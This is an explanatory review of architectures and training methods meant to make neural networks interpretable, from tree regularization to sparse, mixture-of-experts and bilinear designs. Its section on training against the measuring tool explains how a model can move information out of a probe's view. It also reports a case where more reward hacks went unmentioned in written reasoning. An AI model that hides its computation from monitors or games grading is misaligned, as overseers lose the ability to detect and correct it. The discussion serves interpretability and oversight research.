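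Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people found the explanations more useful. Participants had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and they saw a new explanation after each change. The 54 people in the final analysis needed 8.00 changes on average with the EXPO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose EXPO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. Most of those who preferred the ordinary network cited how quickly they could reach the target. Plumb and colleagues think these participants probably benefited from that network's erratic behaviour, which could make the price jump into the target range unexpectedly.

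A network that is easy to explain with one tool may be hard to explain with another. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME explains small decision trees poorly, which makes sense because a tree's output jumps at each threshold and LIME's linear approximations can't capture jumps. Tree regularization and EXPO therefore push networks towards different kinds of function, though both are meant to make networks interpretable.

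### Training a language model to suit a sparse autoencoder

Trees and local linear fits describe inputs and outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, describes what happens in between. In an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, researchers trained SAEs alongside a small language model and added the SAEs' losses to the model's own:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\left(\frac{L_{\text{reconstruct},i}}{\lVert X_i\rVert}+L_{\text{sparsity},i}\right)$$

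where $K$ is the number of layers with an SAE and $X_i$ is the vector of activations at layer $i$. Normally only the SAE adapts to the model, but here the model adapts to the SAE as well. The researchers divided the reconstruction error by the size of the activations so that the model would not reduce it just by shrinking them. Some incentive to shrink remains, because smaller activations also lower the sparsity term.

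The model predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. It had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, with an SAE before and after every transformer block. The target for the SAEs used during training was about 10 active directions per input. The researchers then discarded these SAEs and trained new ones on the finished model and on a model trained without the penalty. To compare the models, they replaced each model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse its predictions became.

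Across ten pairs of models, with about 50 active directions, the penalty usually reduced this damage. The results were least reliable at layer 3, where the penalty sometimes increased the damage. The penalty also reduced the damage from replacing the activations at every layer at once, which matters for tracing circuits through the whole model. The penalized models also predicted the text slightly better, possibly because the penalty limited overfitting to a small data set.

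Training fresh SAEs shows that the penalty changed the language model, not only the SAEs trained with it. It does not show that the directions are easier to understand, because a model could also need fewer active directions if each one now combined several features. The researchers saw no sign of this when they worked with the features but had no measurement that would rule it out.

### Choosing where a concept goes

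Researchers who search a trained model for a concept can't easily tell whether they have found every place where the model represents it. Sparse concept anchoring tries to avoid this search by choosing the concept's location before training. Unlike a layer of labelled concepts, it needs labels for only a few examples and doesn't constrain where the model represents any other concept.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on autoencoders that squeeze a colour's red, green and blue values through a layer of four or five neurons and then rebuild the colour. The network scales this layer's activation vector, $z$, to length 1, which rules out any trick that depends on making activations small. For the few examples labelled "red", the loss includes an anchor term:

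$$1-z\cdot v$$

where $v$ is the direction reserved for red, in this case the first neuron's axis. The term is 0 when an example points along $v$, 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees and 2 in the opposite direction. A separation term for all examples averages $(z_i\cdot z_j)^{100}$ over pairs. The high exponent means that it affects only near-duplicates: a dot product of 0.99 contributes 0.37, and one of 0.9 contributes 0.00003.

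About 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had the label. The labels were deliberately noisy. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, a post about earlier experiments with the same colours, describes a rule that labelled pure red only half the time and sometimes labelled other colours. In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski also confined vibrant colours to a plane, which took about 108 more labels (0.11%).

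They then tried to remove red in two ways. While the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of $z$ along $v$. Ablation permanently zeroes all weights into and out of the red neuron. Replacing pure red with medium grey would give a squared error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give 0.33 on average. The table gives the error each intervention added.

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: ablation | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: ablation |
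|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, ablation destroyed cyan along with red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and no term in the loss kept other colours off the far end of red's axis. Suppression left cyan intact, which is odd because the published formula removes the component along $v$ whatever its sign. Perhaps the code removes it only from colours on red's side of the axis.

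Fraser and Wielopolski fixed the ablation problem by adding repulsion terms that push every example, including red ones, away from the reserved axis. These terms are strong early in training, to clear the axis, and weaken later so that the anchor can pull red onto it. They need no labels. The network with repulsion also had an extra neuron in its narrow layer and more hidden layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repulsion.

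The table describes the best model from 60 training runs of each design. To compare runs, Fraser and Wielopolski measured how closely the added error followed a colour's similarity to red, with 1 as a perfect match. For ablation with repulsion, the selected model scored 0.98, but the average across runs was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The anchor-only model scored 0.37. Training 60 models to select the best one is easy for a network this small but infeasible for a large language model.

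Colours also suit the method unusually well, because their similarities are unambiguous and three numbers describe them completely. In a transformer, the residual stream might carry a concept around the anchored layer, or attention might copy it from another token. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later post about the method, lists transformers as the most pressing next test. Ablation may also leave unusually small activations for a removed colour before the network rescales them, which could help someone find and restore what was removed.

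### Training against the measuring tool

All of these methods are open to the objection that training against a measuring tool can improve the score without improving the thing measured. Suppose a model represents some unwanted information in the first of two activations, and a probe reads that activation. Penalizing the probe's reading pushes the first activation towards zero. If the information still helps with the task, training can move it to the second activation and adjust the later layers to use it there. The probe then reads zero while the model behaves as before, and the developers can no longer use the probe to detect the information.

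The formula for tree regularization has a loophole of this kind. The penalty counts the tree's questions but not its disagreements with the network. If some of the network's behaviour is too intricate for the tree to learn, pruning may remove the questions that partly captured it, which lowers the penalty. The measured agreement suggests that this was not the main effect, but training did not reward agreement directly. The surrogate creates a second loophole, because training could produce weights for which the estimated path length is low and the real one is high. Wu and colleagues checked for this and found that the estimate tracked the true length during training.

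A small Google experiment on written reasoning offers an analogy, though not evidence about internal representations. When training acted directly on a model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks (ways of gaming the grading) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* answers that anchoring does not reward a model for hiding a concept, because the loss only encourages the model to represent red in a particular place. This fairly distinguishes anchoring from penalizing a probe's reading, but it applies less well to the repulsion terms, which push red examples away from the reserved axis early in training. A network with spare capacity could also keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere without raising the anchor term. In the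 colour model, the error after ablation was about what would be expected if no second copy existed, but the model's narrow layer had only five neurons, which left little room for one.

Another reply is to avoid passing gradients through the evaluator. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, accepts that naive training against a probe fails. Goodfire instead rewarded a language model for avoiding hallucinations, using a probe that ran on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can't improve its reward by rearranging its own activations, because the probe doesn't read them. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. This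 is encouraging, but it concerns one behaviour, and the purpose was to change what the model does, not to make its internals easier to read.

Developers could also train with some tools and test with others. Goodfire suggests using faster tools such as SAEs during training and saving slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, for a final check. It describes such solutions as hypothetical so far. EXPO has passed a small test of this kind, since neither MAPLE nor the participants in the user study were involved in training. But its data sets had only 7 to 102 input features, and the test concerned explanations of outputs. The new SAEs in the Shakespeare experiment were a weaker check, because they were the same kind of tool as the ones used in training. Goodfire notes that even different tools may rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent features, so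 they could all miss the same computation.

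## Activation functions and gates that limit how many neurons fire

An activation function runs on every input, so designers can use it to limit activity without adding a term to the loss. A mild limit makes strong activations in a layer suppress weak ones. A stricter limit sets all but a fixed number of activations to zero. Gates can select which neurons to use before the network computes their activations.

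### SoLU: making neurons compete

Many transformers use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies a neuron's input $x$ by roughly $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, a number between 0 and 1. That number depends only on the neuron's own input. In the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

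The softmax factors add up to 1, so a neuron can get a larger share only if others get less.

| Input | Output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | unchanged |

In the first row, the large inputs are four times the small ones, but the large outputs are about 80 times the small ones. The other rows show why SoLU might discourage superposition. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost intact, while one that four neurons share equally shrinks to a quarter of its size. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU reduces the second to length 1. This shrinkage may push training to line features up with neurons.

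To test this, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They picked 60 random neurons from each model and judged each neuron without knowing which model it came from. A judge read about 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron, taking a minute or two, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

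The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The latter is a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which are harder to recognize in two minutes, but they do not rule out that SoLU works less well at that size.

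### How LayerNorm lets suppressed features back in

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed almost all of this loss, and every SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size. In the blinded test, the SoLU models had this extra LayerNorm and the ordinary models did not, though the judges looked at the SoLU activations from before it. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may not account for all of the gain.

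The extra LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does, because SoLU can shrink a whole vector and LayerNorm then rescales it. The vector (2, 0, 2, 0) has a mean and standard deviation of 1, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1). The vector (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) is ten times smaller, but its mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so later layers receive the same (1, −1, 1, −1).

The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so LayerNorm cancels it:

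$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

The exponential remains, so a large activation still drowns out small ones in the same vector. But if all the activations are small, LayerNorm scales them back up. Suppose one feature has the first neuron to itself, and another feature is spread over the other three:

| Active feature | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
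| First | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Second | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30) | (−1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |
| Both | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

The second feature vanishes when the first is present, but on its own it reaches later layers as strongly as the first. Someone who inspected only the strongest activations after SoLU would probably miss it.

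Elhage and colleagues found signs that real models do this. They compared passages that activated neurons at different strengths before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning, many more passages failed to fit that meaning after the LayerNorm, especially when the activation was weak. One of the researchers saw the same pattern when he sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mostly in descriptions of body parts. He knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which came from after, so his judgement may have been biased. The recovery in performance also suggests that models need these hidden features, though Elhage and colleagues call that evidence circumstantial.

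They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features they could not find before. In the early MLP layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. However, a researcher who sees so many clear neurons may wrongly conclude that the whole layer is understood.

After publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about the test. A neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and their judges saw only the strong activations. An architecture that pushes one feature per neuron to high values can do well on this test without making its neurons monosemantic.

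### TopK gating and dead neurons

A TopK gate keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into (4, 0, 4, 0), and no later LayerNorm can recover the lost 1s. Unlike L1, the soft alternative, TopK needs no penalty coefficient. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make language models sparser and dropped L1 because it was hard to tune and did little to reduce the number of active neurons.

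But the gate keeps the $k$ largest activations even if they are small. With $k=2$, it turns (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) into (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0), so a neuron can still respond weakly to something unrelated if fewer than $k$ others respond more strongly. Up to $k$ neurons can also share a feature. With 8,192 neurons and $k=8$, a layer has about $5\times10^{26}$ possible sets of active neurons, so it can encode information in combinations of neurons that have little meaning individually. TopK guarantees sparsity, but experiments are needed to show whether the neurons specialize.

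TopK also creates dead neurons more easily than ReLU. A neuron outside the top $k$ on a token gets no gradient from that token, because a small change to its weights does not affect the output. If it is always outside the top $k$, it never learns, even if its activation is positive. The usual remedy is resampling, which researchers borrowed from sparse autoencoders. They periodically give new random weights to neurons that almost never fire.

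Many language models already contain a softer kind of gate. A gated linear unit computes two lists of numbers from the same input, passes one through a sigmoid or a similar function, and multiplies the two lists together:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = (xW)\odot\sigma(xV)$$

Gao and colleagues include these units in their survey of interpretable designs because a gate near zero suppresses its neuron, but they note that such gates do not enforce strict sparsity. A gate of 0.01 leaves a neuron active at 1% of its strength, and later weights can scale the signal back up.

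### The Sparse Transformer

TopK gates have been common in sparse autoencoders, which explain a model from outside. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put one inside every MLP layer of a language model:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of it, each on about 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The MLP layers had between 1 and 64 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the gate kept 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or all of them in the dense versions. Every 1,000 steps, they resampled any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

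Even with resampling, 22.9% of neurons were dead in the widest model with $k=8$. Korznikov and colleagues therefore chose the next narrower model, where 3.5% were dead. Each of its layers has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight of them, or 0.1%, fire on any token.

GPT-4o-mini described what activated each of 100 random neurons. Using only that description, it then tried to tell ten new passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

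| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192, at most 8 active | 0.866 |

The Sparse Transformer's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with the same loss, and about three and a half times as far above chance. The comparison with the dense model of equal width is more informative, because it shows that extra neurons alone help only a little. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the experiment does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

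The test used active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so it may still miss some weak, unrelated responses. Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at several activation strengths for 20 random neurons, and considered all 20 interpretable. One fires on the colon or dash just before a story reveals a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". At about a tenth of its maximum strength, it also fires on the "it" in "Lily didn't like it", where no surprise follows. Elhage and colleagues came to see that their own test could miss such responses too, but here researchers can see the weak activations because no LayerNorm hides them.

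The small number of active neurons also leads to small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when every MLP neuron except a chosen 11 was set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were set to zero. The 11 included neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", and one for a character being hungry. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit that kept 95% of the probability had 12 neurons. Such a circuit can be only part of the explanation. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model kept 90% of the original probability without them, so other neurons must be able to do the same job.

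Sparsity has a price, which Korznikov and colleagues report as width. They fitted a formula to the losses of all their models:

$$\text{loss}\approx1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the stream's 256 dimensions, and $K$ is the number the gate keeps. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. That sounds cheap, but it compares two sparse models. Against the dense model with the same loss, the Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons.

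The paper doesn't report how much computation the model needs, but the architecture is enough to estimate it. The model must compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer for each token. The equally good dense model needs about 0.5 million for each whole MLP layer. The sparse MLP layers therefore take about four times as much computation if the hardware can skip the zeros in the second matrix, and about eight times as much if it can't.

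Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test post-hoc tools. Each MLP layer's output in this network is a sum of a few known directions, which matches the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. Even so, an autoencoder with the correct number of directions recovered them poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

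In another experiment, they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one combined sparse neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have nothing obvious in common. This supports the view that neurons become polysemantic when a layer has too few neurons for the features it represents, though the dense layer was trained only to copy the sparse one, not to predict text.

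### Choosing neurons before computing them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids computing most of its neurons by choosing first. It divides an MLP layer into several smaller MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$\sum_j \omega_j f_j(x)$$

where $f_j$ is expert $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it doesn't pick. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the same as one very wide MLP layer whose activations are multiplied by the router's weights. If the router picks two of eight experts with 2,048 neurons each, at least 12,288 of the 16,384 neurons are zero.

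Developers adopted MoE models for efficiency, but the models' neurons may also be easier to interpret. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained probes to detect concepts from one neuron, then from several. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, a probe should need several to detect it. In MoE models, single-neuron probes often did nearly as well as probes that used many neurons, while in dense models single-neuron probes did much worse. This is evidence about individual neurons, not just routing. But a neuron that detects a concept well in the test examples may respond to other things in other text.

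Adding experts may also make each one more specialized. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024) removed experts from image classifiers one at a time and recorded which classes lost accuracy. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number rose to 1,024, the average expert came closer to serving a single class. Because the experiment removed whole experts, it doesn't show whether the neurons inside them are specialized.

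### Hundreds of thousands of small experts

If this trend continues, a model with enough small experts might not need a sparse autoencoder. The forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* describes the goal as a large pool of units "whose contributions to the residual stream are individually legible". The difficulty is memory, because every expert needs its own weights.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, get around this by building experts from shared parts. In one version of Monet, each layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves. Expert $(i,j)$ joins input half $i$ to output half $j$:

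$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b^1_i)+b^2_j$$

This gives $512\times512=262{,}144$ experts per layer from only 1,024 parts. The other version splits each expert into a left and a right half instead.

This saving makes the experts less independent of one another. All 512 experts with the same input half detect exactly the same patterns and differ only in what they write to the residual stream. The router also picks the two halves separately, so a single set of routing choices that activates experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) for a token will also activate (1, 2) and (2, 1). Monet has several routing heads that choose independently, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

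Park and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One encourages the router to use all the experts about equally often, and the other to strongly favour one expert for each token. Equal use matters because an expert can go unused, just as a neuron can die, and Gao and colleagues warn that this risk grows with the number of experts. Equal use may not help interpretability, though, since some topics are more common than others in a body of text.

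Monet was slightly less capable than models with the Llama architecture. Park and colleagues trained both on the same number of tokens and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks. At about 4 billion parameters, the better version of Monet scored 51.1% and the Llama model 52.0%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. For comparison, replacing the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder reconstructions lowered its average from 57.1% to 47.3%.

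The evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic is weaker. Park and colleagues show the tokens for which the router favoured a given expert. They label expert 147,040 "Chemical Compounds", and its top examples include HClO and SO₂, but also the "F" in "Formula F1 and Formula F2", which seem to be product names. The expert may respond to letters in anything that looks like a formula. The examples also show only when the router picks the expert, not what the expert's neurons compute.

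*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) looks at the experts' outputs instead. For each of 8,192 experts, the researchers listed the ten words its output weights favoured most. For about 15% of the experts, all ten belonged to one clear category. Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% mostly handled very common tokens and oddities of the tokenizer. Most of the experts were not obviously monosemantic, even though they were small and numerous.

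### MoE-X and the chess test

Yang and colleagues kept the number of experts low and worked on the neurons inside them. Their model, MoE-X, changes an ordinary MoE model in two ways. It uses ReLU in place of GELU, and its router prefers experts in which few neurons will fire. Counting the active neurons would mean computing every expert, so the router estimates the number from averages of each expert's weights:

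$$\text{active neurons}\approx D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

Here $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. If $D=2{,}048$ and $\sigma=1$, an expert with $\mu=-1$ should have about 325 active neurons and one with $\mu=-2$ about 47, so the router would rank the second higher. The estimates closely tracked the true counts.

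To measure interpretability, they trained models to predict the moves in written records of chess games. The board position is known exactly, so it can serve as an answer key. To compute the coverage score, they find the neuron that best detects each property of the board and average those neurons' accuracy. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together can recover the board. The table includes PEER, an earlier design in which each expert is a single neuron, and Switch, an ordinary MoE model.

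| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, gated linear unit | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All the models predicted moves about equally well. SoLU, Monet and PEER scored below the plain GELU model on both measures, although SoLU and Monet were designed to be more interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet and PEER scored poorly because their routers choose experts through combinations of shared parts, so the experts can't act independently. Chess records are a narrow kind of text, and a design that does badly on them could still produce readable neurons in a model of English. But the results are a good reason not to trust designers' claims that an architecture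 is interpretable until someone else has tested them.

Coverage is the score that matters for individual neurons, and MoE-X's is hardly better than Switch's. Most of MoE-X's advantage over the dense GELU model comes from being an MoE model at all. Some of that advantage may be an artefact, because the MoE models had four times as many neurons in total, which makes a search for the best neuron more likely to succeed. The gain in reconstruction is clearer, with the switch to ReLU alone raising the score from 0.734 to 0.829. An ordinary router makes the layer sparse across experts but leaves each chosen expert dense. Switching from GELU to ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091, almost every neuron in the two chosen experts, to about 166.

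Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary web text. The small model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for Switch, and the medium model had 14.8, compared with 15.4. A language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 random neurons and used them to predict when each neuron would fire. The small MoE-X did about as well on this test as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium one did better. The test drew equally on all levels of activation, so it is better evidence of monosemantic neurons than the blinded test of SoLU.

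### Sparsely gated linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduces each expert to a single neuron, as PEER does, and then removes its activation function. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and keeps the eight with the highest scores. The layer computes

$$\sum_{i\,:\,g_i\neq0} g_i\,w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ is the score of neuron $i$. The full layer adds up 16 such sums, each with its own pool, so at most 128 neurons are active for each token. In the largest models, these hold less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters.

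Each neuron is linear, but the layer isn't, because the input also determines which neurons run. Suppose $z$ is a single number and the gate picks one of two neurons. The first multiplies its input by 1 and has a score of $z$, and the second multiplies by 3 and has a score of $-z$. For an input of 2, the gate picks the first neuron, and the output is $2\times1\times2=4$. For −2, it picks the second, and the output is $2\times3\times(-2)=-12$, whereas a linear layer that gave 4 for an input of 2 would give −4.

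Schug gave different designs the same amount of computation, at four budgets, and compared their perplexity on general text. The linear neurons improved on ordinary MLP layers and were competitive with the MoE designs. Putting an activation function back made them worse:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear neurons | 18.19 |
| With Swish | 20.64 |
| With GELU | 20.84 |
| With ReLU | 21.09 |

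This is the opposite of MoE-X, where ReLU helped. One possible reason is that the gate has already selected the neurons, so if a ReLU then sets one of them to zero, the layer wastes one of the few neurons it can use. Sparse layers can still take longer to train than dense layers that use the same amount of computation, because current hardware is much faster at dense calculations.

Once the gate has selected the neurons, the rest of the layer is a matrix that researchers can study with ordinary linear algebra. Schug calls the selected neurons and their scores a circuit and compares circuits by the similarity of their scores. In a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, the circuits most similar to the one for "dog" included those for "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse". The circuits most similar to the one for "wore" had no apparent connection to that word.

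Schug also tested whether the circuits affect which fact the model retrieves. In sentences like "The turtle was slow", he replaced the scores at one word with those from a sentence about a different noun. This moved the prediction partway towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was larger when he changed the scores at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun.

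These experiments concern sets of neurons, and a neuron that helps process "dog" could also appear in circuits for unrelated words. Some of the similarity between circuits may come from the gate's design, which saves computation by building each neuron's score from two shared parts. Neurons with a part in common tend to fire together. A linear neuron is also harder to label than a ReLU neuron in one respect, because its activation can be negative as well as positive. The description has to cover both of the opposite directions in which the neuron can push the model's prediction.

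## Architectures built from parts that can be read directly

Some designs, like Schug's linear neurons, use operations with a simple mathematical meaning, so a reader can write out at least part of the computation exactly. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and self-explaining networks are other examples. Gao and colleagues warn that such designs can be less expressive and slower to train. These designs also vary widely in how much of the network stays opaque.

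### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the nonlinear function:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Another matrix then maps $g(x)$ into the residual stream. Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would suit interpretability, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a way to decompose them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) developed this method further in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

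Neuron $a$ has two rows of weights, $w_a$ and $v_a$, and outputs $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, which equals $x^{\top}(w_a v_a^{\top})x$. Suppose we care about one direction in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises the score for the digit 5. Each neuron contributes to it with some fixed coefficient $u_a$, so the total is

$$\sum_a u_a\,g_a(x)=x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_a u_a\,w_a v_a^{\top}$$

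The transpose of $Q$ gives the same number for every $x$, so we can replace $Q$ with the average of the two, which is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and therefore

$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector of $Q$ is a pattern in the input. The layer squares the dot product of the input and the pattern, then multiplies it by the eigenvalue, which sets how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. The output is a sum of these terms, with no cross terms between patterns. Because $Q$ depends only on the weights, the patterns can be found without any data.

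For example, a neuron that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ has

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

after averaging. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives

$$x_1x_2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

If only $x_1$ is active, at strength 1, the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both inputs are active at strength 1, the terms are 1 and 0. The neuron therefore works as an AND gate, and it can be recognized by a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign.

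Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this shape in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature makes words like "good" more likely, but only when a negation such as "not" occurs together with a feature that would otherwise favour words like "bad". The output feature's two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and an approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. Pearce and colleagues describe this circuit as cherry-picked.

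The method works best on a single-layer bilinear classifier of handwritten digits. Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction matter, and keeping just a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 and are much more reproducible than the features of sparse autoencoders. Pearce and colleagues also built masks from the weights without running the model. Adding one of these masks to images of other digits made the model misclassify them as 3s more often than adding a shuffled copy of the mask did.

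In a deeper language model, nobody knows in advance which output directions to analyze. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which makes the analysis depend on data again. Two eigenvectors were enough to give a correlation above 0.75 for most autoencoder features when the feature was active. But the result depended on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The algebra is also exact for only one layer at a time. Two stacked bilinear layers produce terms that multiply four inputs together, three produce terms with eight, and the attention layers in between are also nonlinear.

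Bilinear layers make a model only slightly less capable. A bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model using SwiGLU, a common gated unit, when both were trained on the same amount of data. The two performed equally well when given the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing its nonlinearity during 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion.

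### Backpack models

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) make the vocabulary the readable part. Every word has a set of sense vectors, usually 16, which are the same in every sentence. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $j$, and the weights $\alpha$ are never negative. A fixed matrix turns $o_i$ into a score for each possible next word. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) uses the same formula for Chinese.

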